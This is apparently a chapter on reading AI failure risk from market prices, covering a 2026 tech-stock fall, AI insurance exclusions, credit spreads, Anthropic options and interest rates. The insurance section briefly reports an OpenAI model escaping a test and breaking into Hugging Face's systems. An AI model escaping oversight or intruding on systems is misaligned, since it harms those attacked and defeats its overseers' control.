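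The calls for a slowdown may still have had a lasting effect. If the Nasdaq typically moves 1.2% a day, its movements over the 22 trading days to 14 October have a standard deviation of about 5.6%, so a permanent loss of 0.6% would be too small to detect. But the recovery rules out a large and lasting repricing of the whole sector, unless good news of the same size happened to arrive within a week.

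### What an event study can and can't recover

Nvidia's fall is less remarkable after adjusting for the market. With a beta of 2, a 0.5% fall in the S&P 500 would have lowered Nvidia's shares by about 1%, leaving an abnormal return of −2.4%. If the shares typically move 2% a day for company-specific reasons, the t-statistic is −1.2. If Nvidia made up 8% of the S&P 500, its own fall accounted for more than half of the index's loss, and the abnormal return should be closer to −3%, which would still not be statistically significant.

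Adding AMD, Micron and the other chipmakers helps little, because they all fell on the same date and usually move together. SoftBank's loss was clearly abnormal, but it had a second cause. In an interview published on the Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027, which means SoftBank must wait longer to sell some of its stake. If OpenAI made up 40% of SoftBank's value and nothing else had changed, a 10.7% fall would mean that investors had cut OpenAI's value by 27%. A delay of a few months in listing can't explain a cut that large. But SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, which probably accounts for some of the loss.

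Comparing two groups of shares on the same day is more informative than comparing either with the index. Oil reached almost $110 a barrel that morning, the ten-year Treasury yield touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise two days later at 88%. These pressures affected nearly every company. The technology sector, which includes the chipmakers, closed down 1.67%, while communication services, dominated by Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If the gap between the two sectors typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, a gap of 4.5 points is three standard deviations. The split within AI shares is therefore much better evidence of a reaction to the calls for a slowdown than the fall in the indices.

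### Harm, spending or regulation

Investors could have sold chip shares because they thought that an AI disaster had become more likely, that companies would buy fewer chips, or that governments would restrict AI. Each belief should have affected other shares differently, as the table shows.

| What investors came to expect | Chipmakers | Software firms | Cloud providers | US government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
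| More chance of serious harm | Fall | Probably fall | Fall | Yields fall as investors look for safety |
| Less spending on chips | Fall most | Rise, if AI competitors improve more slowly | Rise | Yields fall slightly as companies borrow less |
| Tighter regulation | Fall, if rules limit training | Unclear | Probably fall, since the largest also develop models | Little change |
| **Result on 14 September** | Fell | Several rose strongly | Two of the three largest rose in the morning | Ten-year yield went from 4.96% to 4.98% |

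Lower spending is the explanation that best fits the share prices. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on Monday morning Alphabet was up almost 2% and Microsoft 1.6%. Meta, which buys enormous numbers of chips but doesn't rent out computing power on the same scale, was up about 1.4%. The communication services sector closed up 2.79%, which suggests that Alphabet's and Meta's gains lasted, because the two companies make up so much of the sector.

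The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that a slowdown might help such companies because, if AI stopped improving quickly, they could stop adding data centres and collect the returns on those they had already built. He compared this with Amazon's decision after the pandemic to build fewer warehouses and keep using the ones it had, which made its cash flow surge.

Cutting data-centre spending can greatly increase the cash a cloud company has left for shareholders. Suppose a company takes in $150 billion a year after running costs and spends $120 billion of it on data centres, leaving $30 billion. If it cuts that spending by a third, it has $70 billion left, more than twice as much. Its chip suppliers lose up to a third of their revenue from it. The cloud company also gives up whatever the new data centres would have earned later, so its shares rise only if investors doubted that the spending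 would pay off, as many did in September 2026.

Gains in software shares support the same conclusion. Autodesk rose 7.8%, Intuit 5.5% and Adobe 5.3%. Choe noted that such companies had tumbled earlier because investors feared competition from AI products. A slower AI industry would give them more time. Their rise also counts against the idea that higher Treasury yields caused the fall in chip shares. Much of a software company's value lies in distant profits, so higher yields should have hurt software shares too.

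The timing of the fall suggests that investors weren't reacting mainly to a higher probability of harm. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was public by Wednesday 9 September, but shares fell sharply only after three chief executives talked about slowing down, several days after most of the news about the danger was out. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a chief executive about to sell shares has more to lose from saying such things than a departing researcher, so investors might reasonably have believed Amodei and not Coxon. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents was also more specific. But a greater danger doesn't explain why Alphabet and Microsoft, which develop or sell the models in question, were worth more on Monday than on Friday.

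Regulation is harder to dismiss, because investors may have expected it to reduce spending. Two of the three parts of Amodei's plan involved regulation. Luria doubted that the developers would slow down voluntarily, since none had announced a halt to training and each would hesitate to stop while the others continued. If investors agreed, they would have expected chip orders to fall only if governments acted. Trump's remarks should then have reassured them, and the Nasdaq did recover more than half of its early loss. But oil prices also eased around midday, so the recovery can't be attributed to his remarks. The share prices suggest that investors expected less spending on chips, but don't show whether they expected companies or governments to cause it.

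Amazon doesn't fit well, because it has the largest cloud business, yet its shares were down about 1.6% that morning. It is a major investor in Anthropic, which would lose revenue in a slowdown, but so is Alphabet, whose shares rose. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought spending was not in danger and that Meta and software companies would use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. That would explain why their shares rose, but not why chipmakers' shares fell, since companies catching up need chips too.

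A more ordinary explanation is also possible. AI shares had been under pressure for some time because investors worried that prices were too high. Some may have been waiting for a reason to sell chipmakers and buy cheaper software companies. If so, Amodei's essay affected the timing of the fall more than its size. A month of daily returns for the same two groups would help to test this, since a shift already under way should have shown up before 12 September.

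The evidence from government bonds is inconclusive, because yields barely moved while oil prices and the expected rate rise were pushing them up. The bonds of companies that borrow heavily to build data centres would have been a better test, because a slowdown in AI would directly threaten those companies' ability to repay.

### What the fall implied about a slowdown

The size of Nvidia's loss gives a rough idea of how seriously investors took the calls. In the earlier example of a $100 share, a one-year delay in all future cash lowered the price by 8.3%. Nvidia's 3.4% fall is equivalent to a delay of about five months, a 41% chance of a one-year delay, or a 10% chance of permanently losing a third of the company's value.

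The share price can't show which of these very different readings is right, and all three assume that the news caused the whole 3.4% fall. Still, they show that investors were far from certain of a long halt. Luria's view that nobody was "actually slowing down" was apparently the common one.

Analysts disagreed about whether investors were too relaxed. In *AI safety warnings rattle tech stocks* (Lim, 2026), Cusson Leung of KGI Asia said that forecasters of demand for AI hardware had given too little weight to security, social acceptance and regulation, and that a sharp change in expectations could lower the value investors put on each dollar of chipmakers' profits. Michael Chen of Noah ARK argued that demand for computing power to run existing models remained strong even if training slowed, and that competition between companies and countries made a collective pause difficult. So far Chen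 has been right about prices. Chen said investors should next watch for independent evaluations, delayed releases and more spending on monitoring. Unlike an essay, these would be evidence of a real slowdown.

### Larger falls that had nothing to do with safety

Falls in AI shares are common, and several with ordinary causes were larger than the one in September. Nvidia fell 17% on 27 January 2025, losing almost $600 billion in market value, as investors reacted to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model seemed to match leading American ones at a much lower training cost. That was five times Nvidia's percentage fall on 14 September 2026. AI shares fell again on 22 October 2026 because investors worried about high share prices and the cost of financing data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst day* (2026).

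| Date | Main news | S&P 500 | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheaper model | −1.5% | −3.1% |
| 14 September 2026 | Calls to slow AI development | −0.5% | −0.6% |
| 14 October 2026 | Higher inflation | −1.1% | −1.9% |
| 22 October 2026 (during trading) | Cost of financing data centres | −1.4% | −2.8% |

The Nasdaq thus fell about three times as much after an inflation report as it did after three chief executives called for restraint. Individual companies show the same contrast. On 22 October Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, fell 11.6% because the midpoint of its profit forecast was slightly below analysts' expectations. That was almost twice as much as ASML, which is in the same business, fell on 14 September.

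The DeepSeek episode is also a test of the spending explanation, because investors then feared that developers would need fewer chips, and safety was not at issue. Chipmakers fell hardest and Meta rose about 2%, much as in September 2026. The match is imperfect, since Alphabet lost about 4% and Microsoft about 2%. Both faced a cheaper competitor in DeepSeek, a threat that Amodei's essay did not pose.

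The pattern was reversed in February 2026, when Thomson Reuters and RELX each lost roughly 15% in a day after Anthropic released its tool for legal work. Other software and data companies fell with them. Investors feared that AI would improve too quickly for these businesses, so it makes sense that software shares gained in September, when investors briefly thought it might improve more slowly. An investor who owned both chipmakers and software companies was partly protected both times.

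AI shares have also fallen more after disappointing sales than after safety warnings. They fell in April 2026 after reports that OpenAI had missed its targets. AMD fell twice as much on 4 December, after news of OpenAI's revenue shortfall, as it had on 14 September, though the reports about Nvidia may have added to the December fall. Investors could put the size of the shortfall straight into a forecast, but they had no such figure for a slowdown that nobody had yet agreed to.

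The September news included no failure, new law or cancelled order. One would expect a small change in the probability of a large loss to cause a smaller fall, so the comparison does not show that safety matters less to AI shares than inflation or sales. It also gives little indication of how far prices would drop if the loss occurred.

### Bitcoin and the cryptography announcements

A new AI capability can threaten an asset even when every system works as intended. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin's price fell sharply around the same time.

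The owner of a bitcoin spends it by signing a transaction with a secret number, and the network checks the signature with a related public number. Anyone who could work out the secret number from the public one could take the coins. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. This was only partly reassuring for holders of bitcoin, because its signatures rely on a different kind of mathematics.

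Bitcoin pays no interest or dividends, so its value depends on people's confidence that nobody can steal or forge it. If that confidence went, the loss could approach 100%. With L at 100%, the earlier formula gives a price of V(1 − p). If V is $100, a rise in the probability of a complete break from 1% to 6% would lower the price from $99 to $94, a fall of about 5%. Such doubts may be temporary, since Bitcoin's users could adopt a stronger kind of signature, but they would have to agree on one and then move their coins before an attacker stole them.

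Some of the fall may have had causes other than cryptography, because Bitcoin tends to rise and fall with investors' appetite for risk. Bitcoin gained more than 6% on 21 September, when the Nasdaq recovered to a record, and AI shares dropped steeply on 4 December for unrelated reasons. An analyst would first have to subtract the part of the fall that came from a lower appetite for risk, and would still not know which algorithms investors had in mind when they sold.

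Holders of bitcoin bore this loss, so an analyst who watched only Anthropic's shares, which had just set records, would have missed it.

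## Reading insurance, credit and option prices

A share price reflects everything investors expect of a company, so the risk of an AI failure is hard to isolate from it. Some contracts pay out only when something goes wrong, so their prices can help an analyst estimate the hazard rate, the yearly probability that investors assign to a failure, more closely. However, most of these contracts also pay out for reasons unrelated to AI.

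### How to read an insurance premium

Insurance comes closest to a direct price for failure. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million a year for a policy that pays up to $20 million if a company's AI system causes harm. If p is the yearly probability of a loss that reaches the limit, the insurer expects to pay out at least p × $20 million a year. An insurer that doesn't plan to lose money must believe p is no more than 1/20, or 5%. If costs and profit take 40% of the premium, the maximum falls to 3%.

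This ceiling applies only to full losses. The $600,000 left for claims would also cover a 30% chance of a $2 million claim, so a low premium doesn't mean that the insurer expects few failures. The premium also doesn't reflect damage above the limit, because the policy pays the same $20 million whether a failure costs $20 million or $20 billion.

How to read an insurance price also depends on whose loss the policy covers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank paper. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model that causes a $5 million loss, it can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI under those terms. The price of the hospital's insurance is therefore a guide to the hospital's losses but a poor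 guide to OpenAI's.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Most businesses have never paid a separate premium for AI risk. Their general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property, mostly predate generative AI and don't mention it. Insurers call this silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, estimated in a July 2026 report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced.

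Insurers have started to remove cover for AI-related losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three optional exclusions available. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The other two each remove part of that cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a wider exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

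CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. The title overstates the evidence, because the review counted regulatory filings, not policies. A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained that permission while stating it had no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody yet knew how broad each insurer's exclusions would be.

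A company's insurance policies may not cover losses caused by agents, even if none of them excludes such losses. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models, which had escaped from a test. Security officers who studied the case advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user", because a policy that defines it as an employee or contractor might not cover a rogue agent. Insurers' interest in excluding agents predates the disclosure, since Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting such exclusions.

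### Policies written for AI errors

A few insurers sell the cover that others are removing. Munich Re's aiSure comes closest to insuring reliability. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Armilla covers hallucinations, inaccuracies and underperformance up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo's policy covers lawsuits over generative AI, so it would not pay for an error that led to no lawsuit.

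Unlike these limits, the premiums are generally not public. Insurers in the "admitted" market usually have to file their rates with state regulators, where outsiders can look them up. In August 2026, however, no admitted product replaced the excluded cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Specialist insurers mostly negotiate prices in private, so an analyst can seldom calculate the ceiling described above.

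The nearest thing to a published price comes from a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for explicit generative AI cover. For a business that pays $50,000 for a $5 million policy, that is an extra $5,000, or 0.1% of the limit. An insurer could accept that only if it expected a full loss less than once in a thousand years. Many buyers would presumably pay more than 10% extra, but the survey answers don't show how much more.

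Any premium published by Munich Re or AXA XL would probably understate the risk at an average business. Munich Re evaluates a system before insuring it, so its prices would reflect systems that had passed its checks. AXA XL's generative AI cover is open to companies that develop or run their own models, but not to those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

Frontier developers can buy very little cover relative to their size. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which would be 0.02% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm. The warning is about the size of the loss and includes no probability. With so little cover available, insurance would barely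 reduce L, the fraction of the company's value that a serious failure would destroy.

### High losses or unknown ones

An insurer that expects frequent claims can raise its price, so refusing to sell at any price suggests a reason other than a high expected loss.

Some evidence suggests that insurers expect claims to grow. AIG wrote in its filing that claims related to generative AI would "likely increase over time". American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to data from Testudo. But Testudo sells insurance against such lawsuits, the count started from a very low base, and it includes copyright disputes, which are not reliability failures. AI use also grew enormously over those years, so lawsuits per user may not have risen.

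The evidence for ignorance is stronger. A Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded that restricted access to the most capable models left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". More years of claims may not help, because, as Econofact points out, the technology changes so fast that past losses are a weak guide to future ones. Berkley's wording also looks more like a response to ignorance than to a forecast, because an insurer with a good estimate of what AI errors cost would not need to exclude claims in which someone merely alleges that AI was involved.

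Insurers also have reason to refuse a risk they understand if it could hit all their customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies a $1 million policy each, and each has a 1% chance of a full loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims, or $10 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw would hit them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

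The insurer must have that $1 billion available. If its shareholders want an extra 8% a year for putting the money at risk, it has to collect $80 million on top of the $10 million in expected claims, or $90,000 per policy. An analyst who saw that premium would calculate that the probability of a loss was at most 9%, nine times the insurer's own estimate. LawAI makes the more general point that volatile losses force insurers to hold larger capital buffers. Few customers would pay $90,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, so the insurer has little to lose by excluding the risk.

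Insurers also have a commercial motive for excluding AI losses. They spent years removing hacking losses from general policies before selling separate cyber insurance, and lawyers who advise them see the same strategy here. Removing silent cover makes sense even if the expected loss is small, because the insurer wasn't charging for it. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has an interest in keeping it available, but his complaint is consistent with exclusions that go well beyond any measured risk.

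The exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers can't estimate AI losses and fear having to pay many claims at once. An analyst shouldn't raise p because of them, since they are poor evidence that failures are likely. They give a reason to assume larger losses for companies that use AI, because those companies will have to bear more of the cost themselves.

### Default insurance on Oracle, CoreWeave and others

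Lenders, unlike shareholders, gain nothing if a company does better than expected, so the price of its debt concentrates on the chance of disaster. Investors can trade that chance through a credit default swap, a contract in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults. The fee, called the spread, is a percentage of the debt insured. If h is the yearly probability of default and R is the share of the debt that lenders recover afterwards, then roughly

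spread = h × (1 − R)

With a 2% spread and the usual assumption of 40% recovery, h is 2%/0.6, or 3.3% a year. The table shows the same calculation for several companies that build, supply or finance AI.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Five-year spread | Implied yearly probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 20 July | 2.03% | 3.4% |
| Oracle | 14 October | 2.88% | 4.8% |
| Oracle | 4 December | 3.85% | 6.4% |
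| SoftBank | 14 October | 4.24% | 7.1% |
| Nvidia | 24 November | 1.43% | 2.4% |
| CoreWeave | 25 November | 15.34% at its highest | 25.6% |

The October spreads come from KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, and the November ones from *AI债务风险骤升*, on the Chinese investor page CoreWeave Inc-A资讯. *AI债务风险骤升* adds that such probabilities usually exceed the real ones because they include a risk premium. The gap is large for Nvidia. The formula gives 2.4%, but Nvidia's debt had an AA rating, and companies with that rating have historically defaulted at well below 0.1% a year.

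The quotes are also uncertain because these contracts trade between dealers rather than on an exchange, so data companies can report different prices for the same day. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026) gives CoreWeave's spread on 25 November as 13.14%, which implies a 21.9% probability of default. The recovery assumption matters even more. At a spread of 15.34%, the yearly probability of default would be 19% if lenders recovered 20% of their money and 38% if they recovered 60%.

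Debt and doubts about revenue explain most of these spreads. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres, loses money and owes nearly $50 billion. Owen (2026) reported in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* that an S&P Global analyst called a spread of 10% or more a general sign of distress. Owen thought the open question was whether cash would arrive in time. In July, 赵 (2026) reported in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* that Oracle was spending more on data centres than its business brought in. Half of Oracle's future revenue depended on OpenAI, according to *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026) from the news agency 财联社. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* noted that the record spread on 4 December followed the reports that OpenAI's revenue was below target.

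Oracle's record on 20 July came the day before OpenAI acknowledged that its model was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in does not explain the record. 财联社 attributed the rise to doubts about AI spending, which a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, had revived.

Spreads could still be useful after a serious failure at OpenAI, which has no listed shares. If investors came to believe that Oracle's yearly chance of default had risen by one percentage point, because a halted OpenAI could not pay its bills, Oracle's spread should widen by 0.6 points. That would stand out, since the spread widened by only 0.17 to 0.26 points on three days of bad news in the autumn. The level of the spread is much less informative, because it rose by 1.8 points between July and December without an AI failure. Comparing one-year and five-year contracts would also show whether investors feared an immediate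 default or a slow loss of business, which a share price does not show.

### What Anthropic's options show

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. A call gives the right to buy. Both are worth more when the share price is likely to move a lot, so traders can work backwards from an option's price to the volatility it implies. Exchanges including Cboe and Nasdaq introduced options on Anthropic on 23 November, two trading days after its shares began trading, according to *US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (Bulusu, 2026).

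Anthropic's implied volatility rose to 96% a year on the options' second day of trading, Inquisitr reported. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an implied move of about 6% a day. The implied move over a month is about 28%. These figures are standard deviations, so traders expected the shares to stay within these ranges roughly two-thirds of the time.

An event study can use this figure in place of an estimate from Anthropic's few days of returns. If the standard deviation is 6%, a fall on news of a failure would have to reach about 12% to be statistically significant. The true threshold may be slightly lower, because option sellers usually charge for more volatility than later occurs, and some of the expected movement comes from the whole market.

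Option prices can also separate the probability of a failure from its size. A 10% chance of losing 5% and a 1% chance of losing 50% both take 0.5% off a share price, so the share price alone can't distinguish them. The price of a put with a strike 30% below the current share price can, because the put pays out only after the larger loss. When investors fear a collapse, such puts become expensive compared with options whose strikes are near the current price, a difference traders call the skew.

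An analyst can turn the skew into a probability by comparing two puts. Suppose a share trades at $100, and puts that expire in a month cost 60 cents at a strike of $70 and 45 cents at $65. Buying the first and selling the second costs 15 cents and pays $5 if the share ends the month below $65. As with the insurance premium, paying 15 cents for $5 of cover implies that the probability of such a fall is at most 3%, ignoring interest. A sudden rise in that figure after an AI incident would suggest that investors feared worse to come. But a put pays out whatever causes the fall, so a disappointing sales report could raise its price as easily as a rogue agent could.

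Early trading in Anthropic's options gives no sign of a particular fear about AI failures. By noon on 24 November, traders had exchanged almost 300,000 puts and about 200,000 calls. The larger number of puts does not necessarily mean that traders were pessimistic, because the count does not show who started each trade. Some large trades were sales of puts with a strike of $120, for about $40 each. The sellers would profit if the shares ended above $80, so they were betting on a recovery.

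The largest trade, made when the shares were at about $77, was a $7.5 million purchase of puts with a $75 strike, expiring in mid-December. The buyer paid $6.85 a share. A standard pricing formula gives about $6.40 for a put running to 18 December at an implied volatility of 96%, so the buyer paid only slightly more than the general level of volatility would justify. By 4 December, with the shares above $114, the puts must have been nearly worthless.

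### Prediction markets on AI incidents

Prediction markets let people bet directly on a stated event. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens and trades at 10 cents implies a probability of about 10%. In principle, an analyst can read the hazard rate from this price without assuming how much a failure would cost.

Bets on AI incidents attract little money, so one enthusiastic trader can move the price. Prices can also overstate the probability of rare events. Someone who thinks a disaster is impossible can sell the 3-cent contract, but must usually set aside 97 cents for a year to earn those 3 cents, a return of 3.1% when a Treasury bond pays about 5%. Unless the platform pays interest, sellers have little reason to push the price below about 5 cents, even if the true probability is close to zero.

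The terms of the bet can be just as troublesome. A contract on whether an AI system will "cause major damage" needs rules for what counts as major and for deciding whether the AI, its user or a criminal caused it. Even a question about a share price can be ambiguous. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the prediction market Polymarket gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Reports of its value that day ranged from $1.3 trillion to more than $2 trillion, so the answer depended on which share price and share count the rules specified.

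Polymarket also gave an 88.5% chance that Anthropic would list by 31 October, but the company listed on 19 November. One miss is only weak evidence that the market's forecasts are inaccurate, since events with that probability should fail to happen about one time in nine. Checking whether a market's 2% forecasts are accurate would take hundreds of settled bets on AI incidents.

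## Losses too large for a share price to register

The prices of shares, bonds and insurance depend on what the people who buy and sell them stand to gain or lose. In the worst AI failures, most of the loss would fall on other people.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $50 billion. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose at most the $1 trillion their shares are worth, and their expected loss is at most $10 billion. Investors who understand the risk perfectly will therefore mark the shares down by 1% and ignore the other $40 billion of expected harm.

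| Harm, with a 1% chance | Expected loss to society | Most the owners can expect to lose | Share of the loss missing from the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0% |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $10 billion | 80% |
| $50 trillion | $500 billion | $10 billion | 98% |

Once a disaster's potential losses exceed $1 trillion, larger losses don't lower the share price any further. The $10 billion is also an upper limit, because victims would have to prove that the developer was responsible, and customers rarely punish a company for harming outsiders.

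### What limited liability does to safety spending

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how an inability to pay for harm weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm the same as one that causes $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on making it safe.

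In a simplified version of Shavell's model, a company spends x on safety, an accident causes harm H, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Society's total cost is x + p(x)H. If the company's value, V, is less than H, its owners' cost is only x + p(x)V, so they spend too little on safety.

Suppose that spending x billion dollars leaves a chance of disaster of p(x) = 0.1/x. For the $1 trillion developer, the owners' cost is x + 100/x, which is lowest when they spend $10 billion and leave a 1% chance of disaster. Society's cost is x + 500/x, which is lowest when they spend $22.4 billion and leave a 0.45% chance. A different formula for p(x) would change the size of the gap, but the owners would still spend less than is best for society.

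The same incentive affects decisions about when to release a model. If releasing early adds $20 billion to the developer's value but raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 2%, the owners gain $20 billion and lose an expected $10 billion. The shares should rise by about 1% on the news, even though society's expected loss has grown by $50 billion.

Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. The developer could then avoid liability by spending $22.4 billion. In this example, its owners would still prefer to spend $10 billion and risk losing the company, because their total expected cost would be $20 billion. If the company were worth more than $1.25 trillion, a quarter of the harm, they would choose to spend the full $22.4 billion. But a negligence rule works only if courts can tell how much care is enough, which is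 hard when developers themselves are unsure how to measure alignment.

Shavell's argument concerns what benefits owners, but directors may have other aims. Anthropic's board must weigh other people's interests too, and both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted costly pauses in 2026. The people who run a developer would also suffer in a catastrophe. Shavell's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that share-price pressure will produce enough safety spending, but it does not show that every developer spends too little.

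### Betting on extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case, because then even the people who had bet on the disaster would get nothing. The argument that markets can't price it has three premises:

1. A price moves towards the true probability of an event only if people who think the price is wrong can gain by trading.
2. A gain is worth something only if the trader is alive to use it.
3. After extinction, nobody is alive.

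People who think extinction is more likely than others do cannot gain from being right, so their trades will not correct the price.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show mathematically that if investors place no value on money paid after extinction, the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives. For example, a contract that pays $1 in ten years if humans still exist would be worth the same as a safe government bond that pays $1 on the same date, because the bond's owner can't spend the money after extinction either. The two prices would be equal whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%.

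The third premise is true by definition, but the other two have exceptions. A trader can profit before any disaster by selling AI shares and buying them back more cheaply once other investors become alarmed. The trade fails if the alarm never comes or comes too late, but such trades could still move prices if evidence of danger built up over several years.

Catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to bet on, because someone can collect. A put option on a developer's shares would pay out after an AI failure that shut down power grids for a month, provided the exchange reopened and the seller could pay. Those conditions are less likely to hold after a worse disaster, so prices carry gradually less information as disasters get larger, even when they fall well short of extinction.

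Investors who own shares in many companies have more to lose than those who own only the developer's. If $2 trillion of the $5 trillion in harm fell on other listed companies, a pension fund that owned 5% of every company would lose $50 billion on the developer and $100 billion on the rest. But selling its shares in the developer would save only the $50 billion. Damage to the fund's other holdings would not change what a buyer would pay for those shares, so the developer's share price would not reflect the $100 billion. The fund would do better to use its votes to demand more safety spending. At Anthropic, where the founders and a trust hold most of the power, those votes would achieve little.

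People who expect extinction can also spend their savings now. This affects one price, the interest rate, because people who no longer want to save will lend only at a higher rate. But it corrects the market only weakly, because a person can enjoy only so much extra spending, while a trader who spots an underpriced share can keep buying with borrowed money. And each year the world survives, those who spent their savings have less money to influence prices, while those who kept investing have more.

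### What real interest rates might reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to find out whether investors expect either extinction or explosive growth. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* explains that share prices are harder to interpret because advanced AI might raise future profits but would also raise the interest rate investors use to discount them.

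People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract savings. In the simplest model,

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person and ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. The chance of extinction adds to ρ. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to let their spending vary from year to year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their definition of a successful AI transformation, gives 31%.

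High real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of forecasters in 89 countries also linked higher expected growth to higher real rates. The long-term evidence is limited because the American bond data began in 1999 and the growth data ended in 2022, which leaves only about four starting years for a 20-year comparison. No country in the data expected growth anywhere near 30% a year, so applying these results to AI-driven growth of that size means going far beyond past experience.

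The paper lists several exceptions. If AI makes growth faster on average but much less certain, people may save more as a precaution. If people care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours, or if new products keep extra money as useful as ever, faster growth may not discourage saving. A catastrophe with survivors can also lower rates, because a safe bond is especially valuable to people who have lost their income. Fear of extinction and fear of a lesser disaster could therefore push interest rates in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

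Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of leading AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On Chow and colleagues' reasoning, such signs of faster progress should raise real rates.

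In a simple model, each release would have to lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 percentage points, or lower expected growth by 0.049 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would initially have had to put that yearly chance at 2.9% or more, which is about 25% over a decade. Bond investors are unlikely to have believed this in 2022. The relative price of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds also changed, which a change in the chance of extinction alone could not cause.

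A better explanation may be that AI changes who has the money. If the gains go to wealthy people who save most of their income, savings grow and interest rates fall even as the economy grows faster. The economist Caleb Maresca models this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. But his earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that one-year rates could rise to between 10% and 16% if households competed to build up wealth before AI arrived. Because one author's reasonable assumptions can lead to such different rates, an analyst can't infer investors' beliefs about AI from the rate alone.

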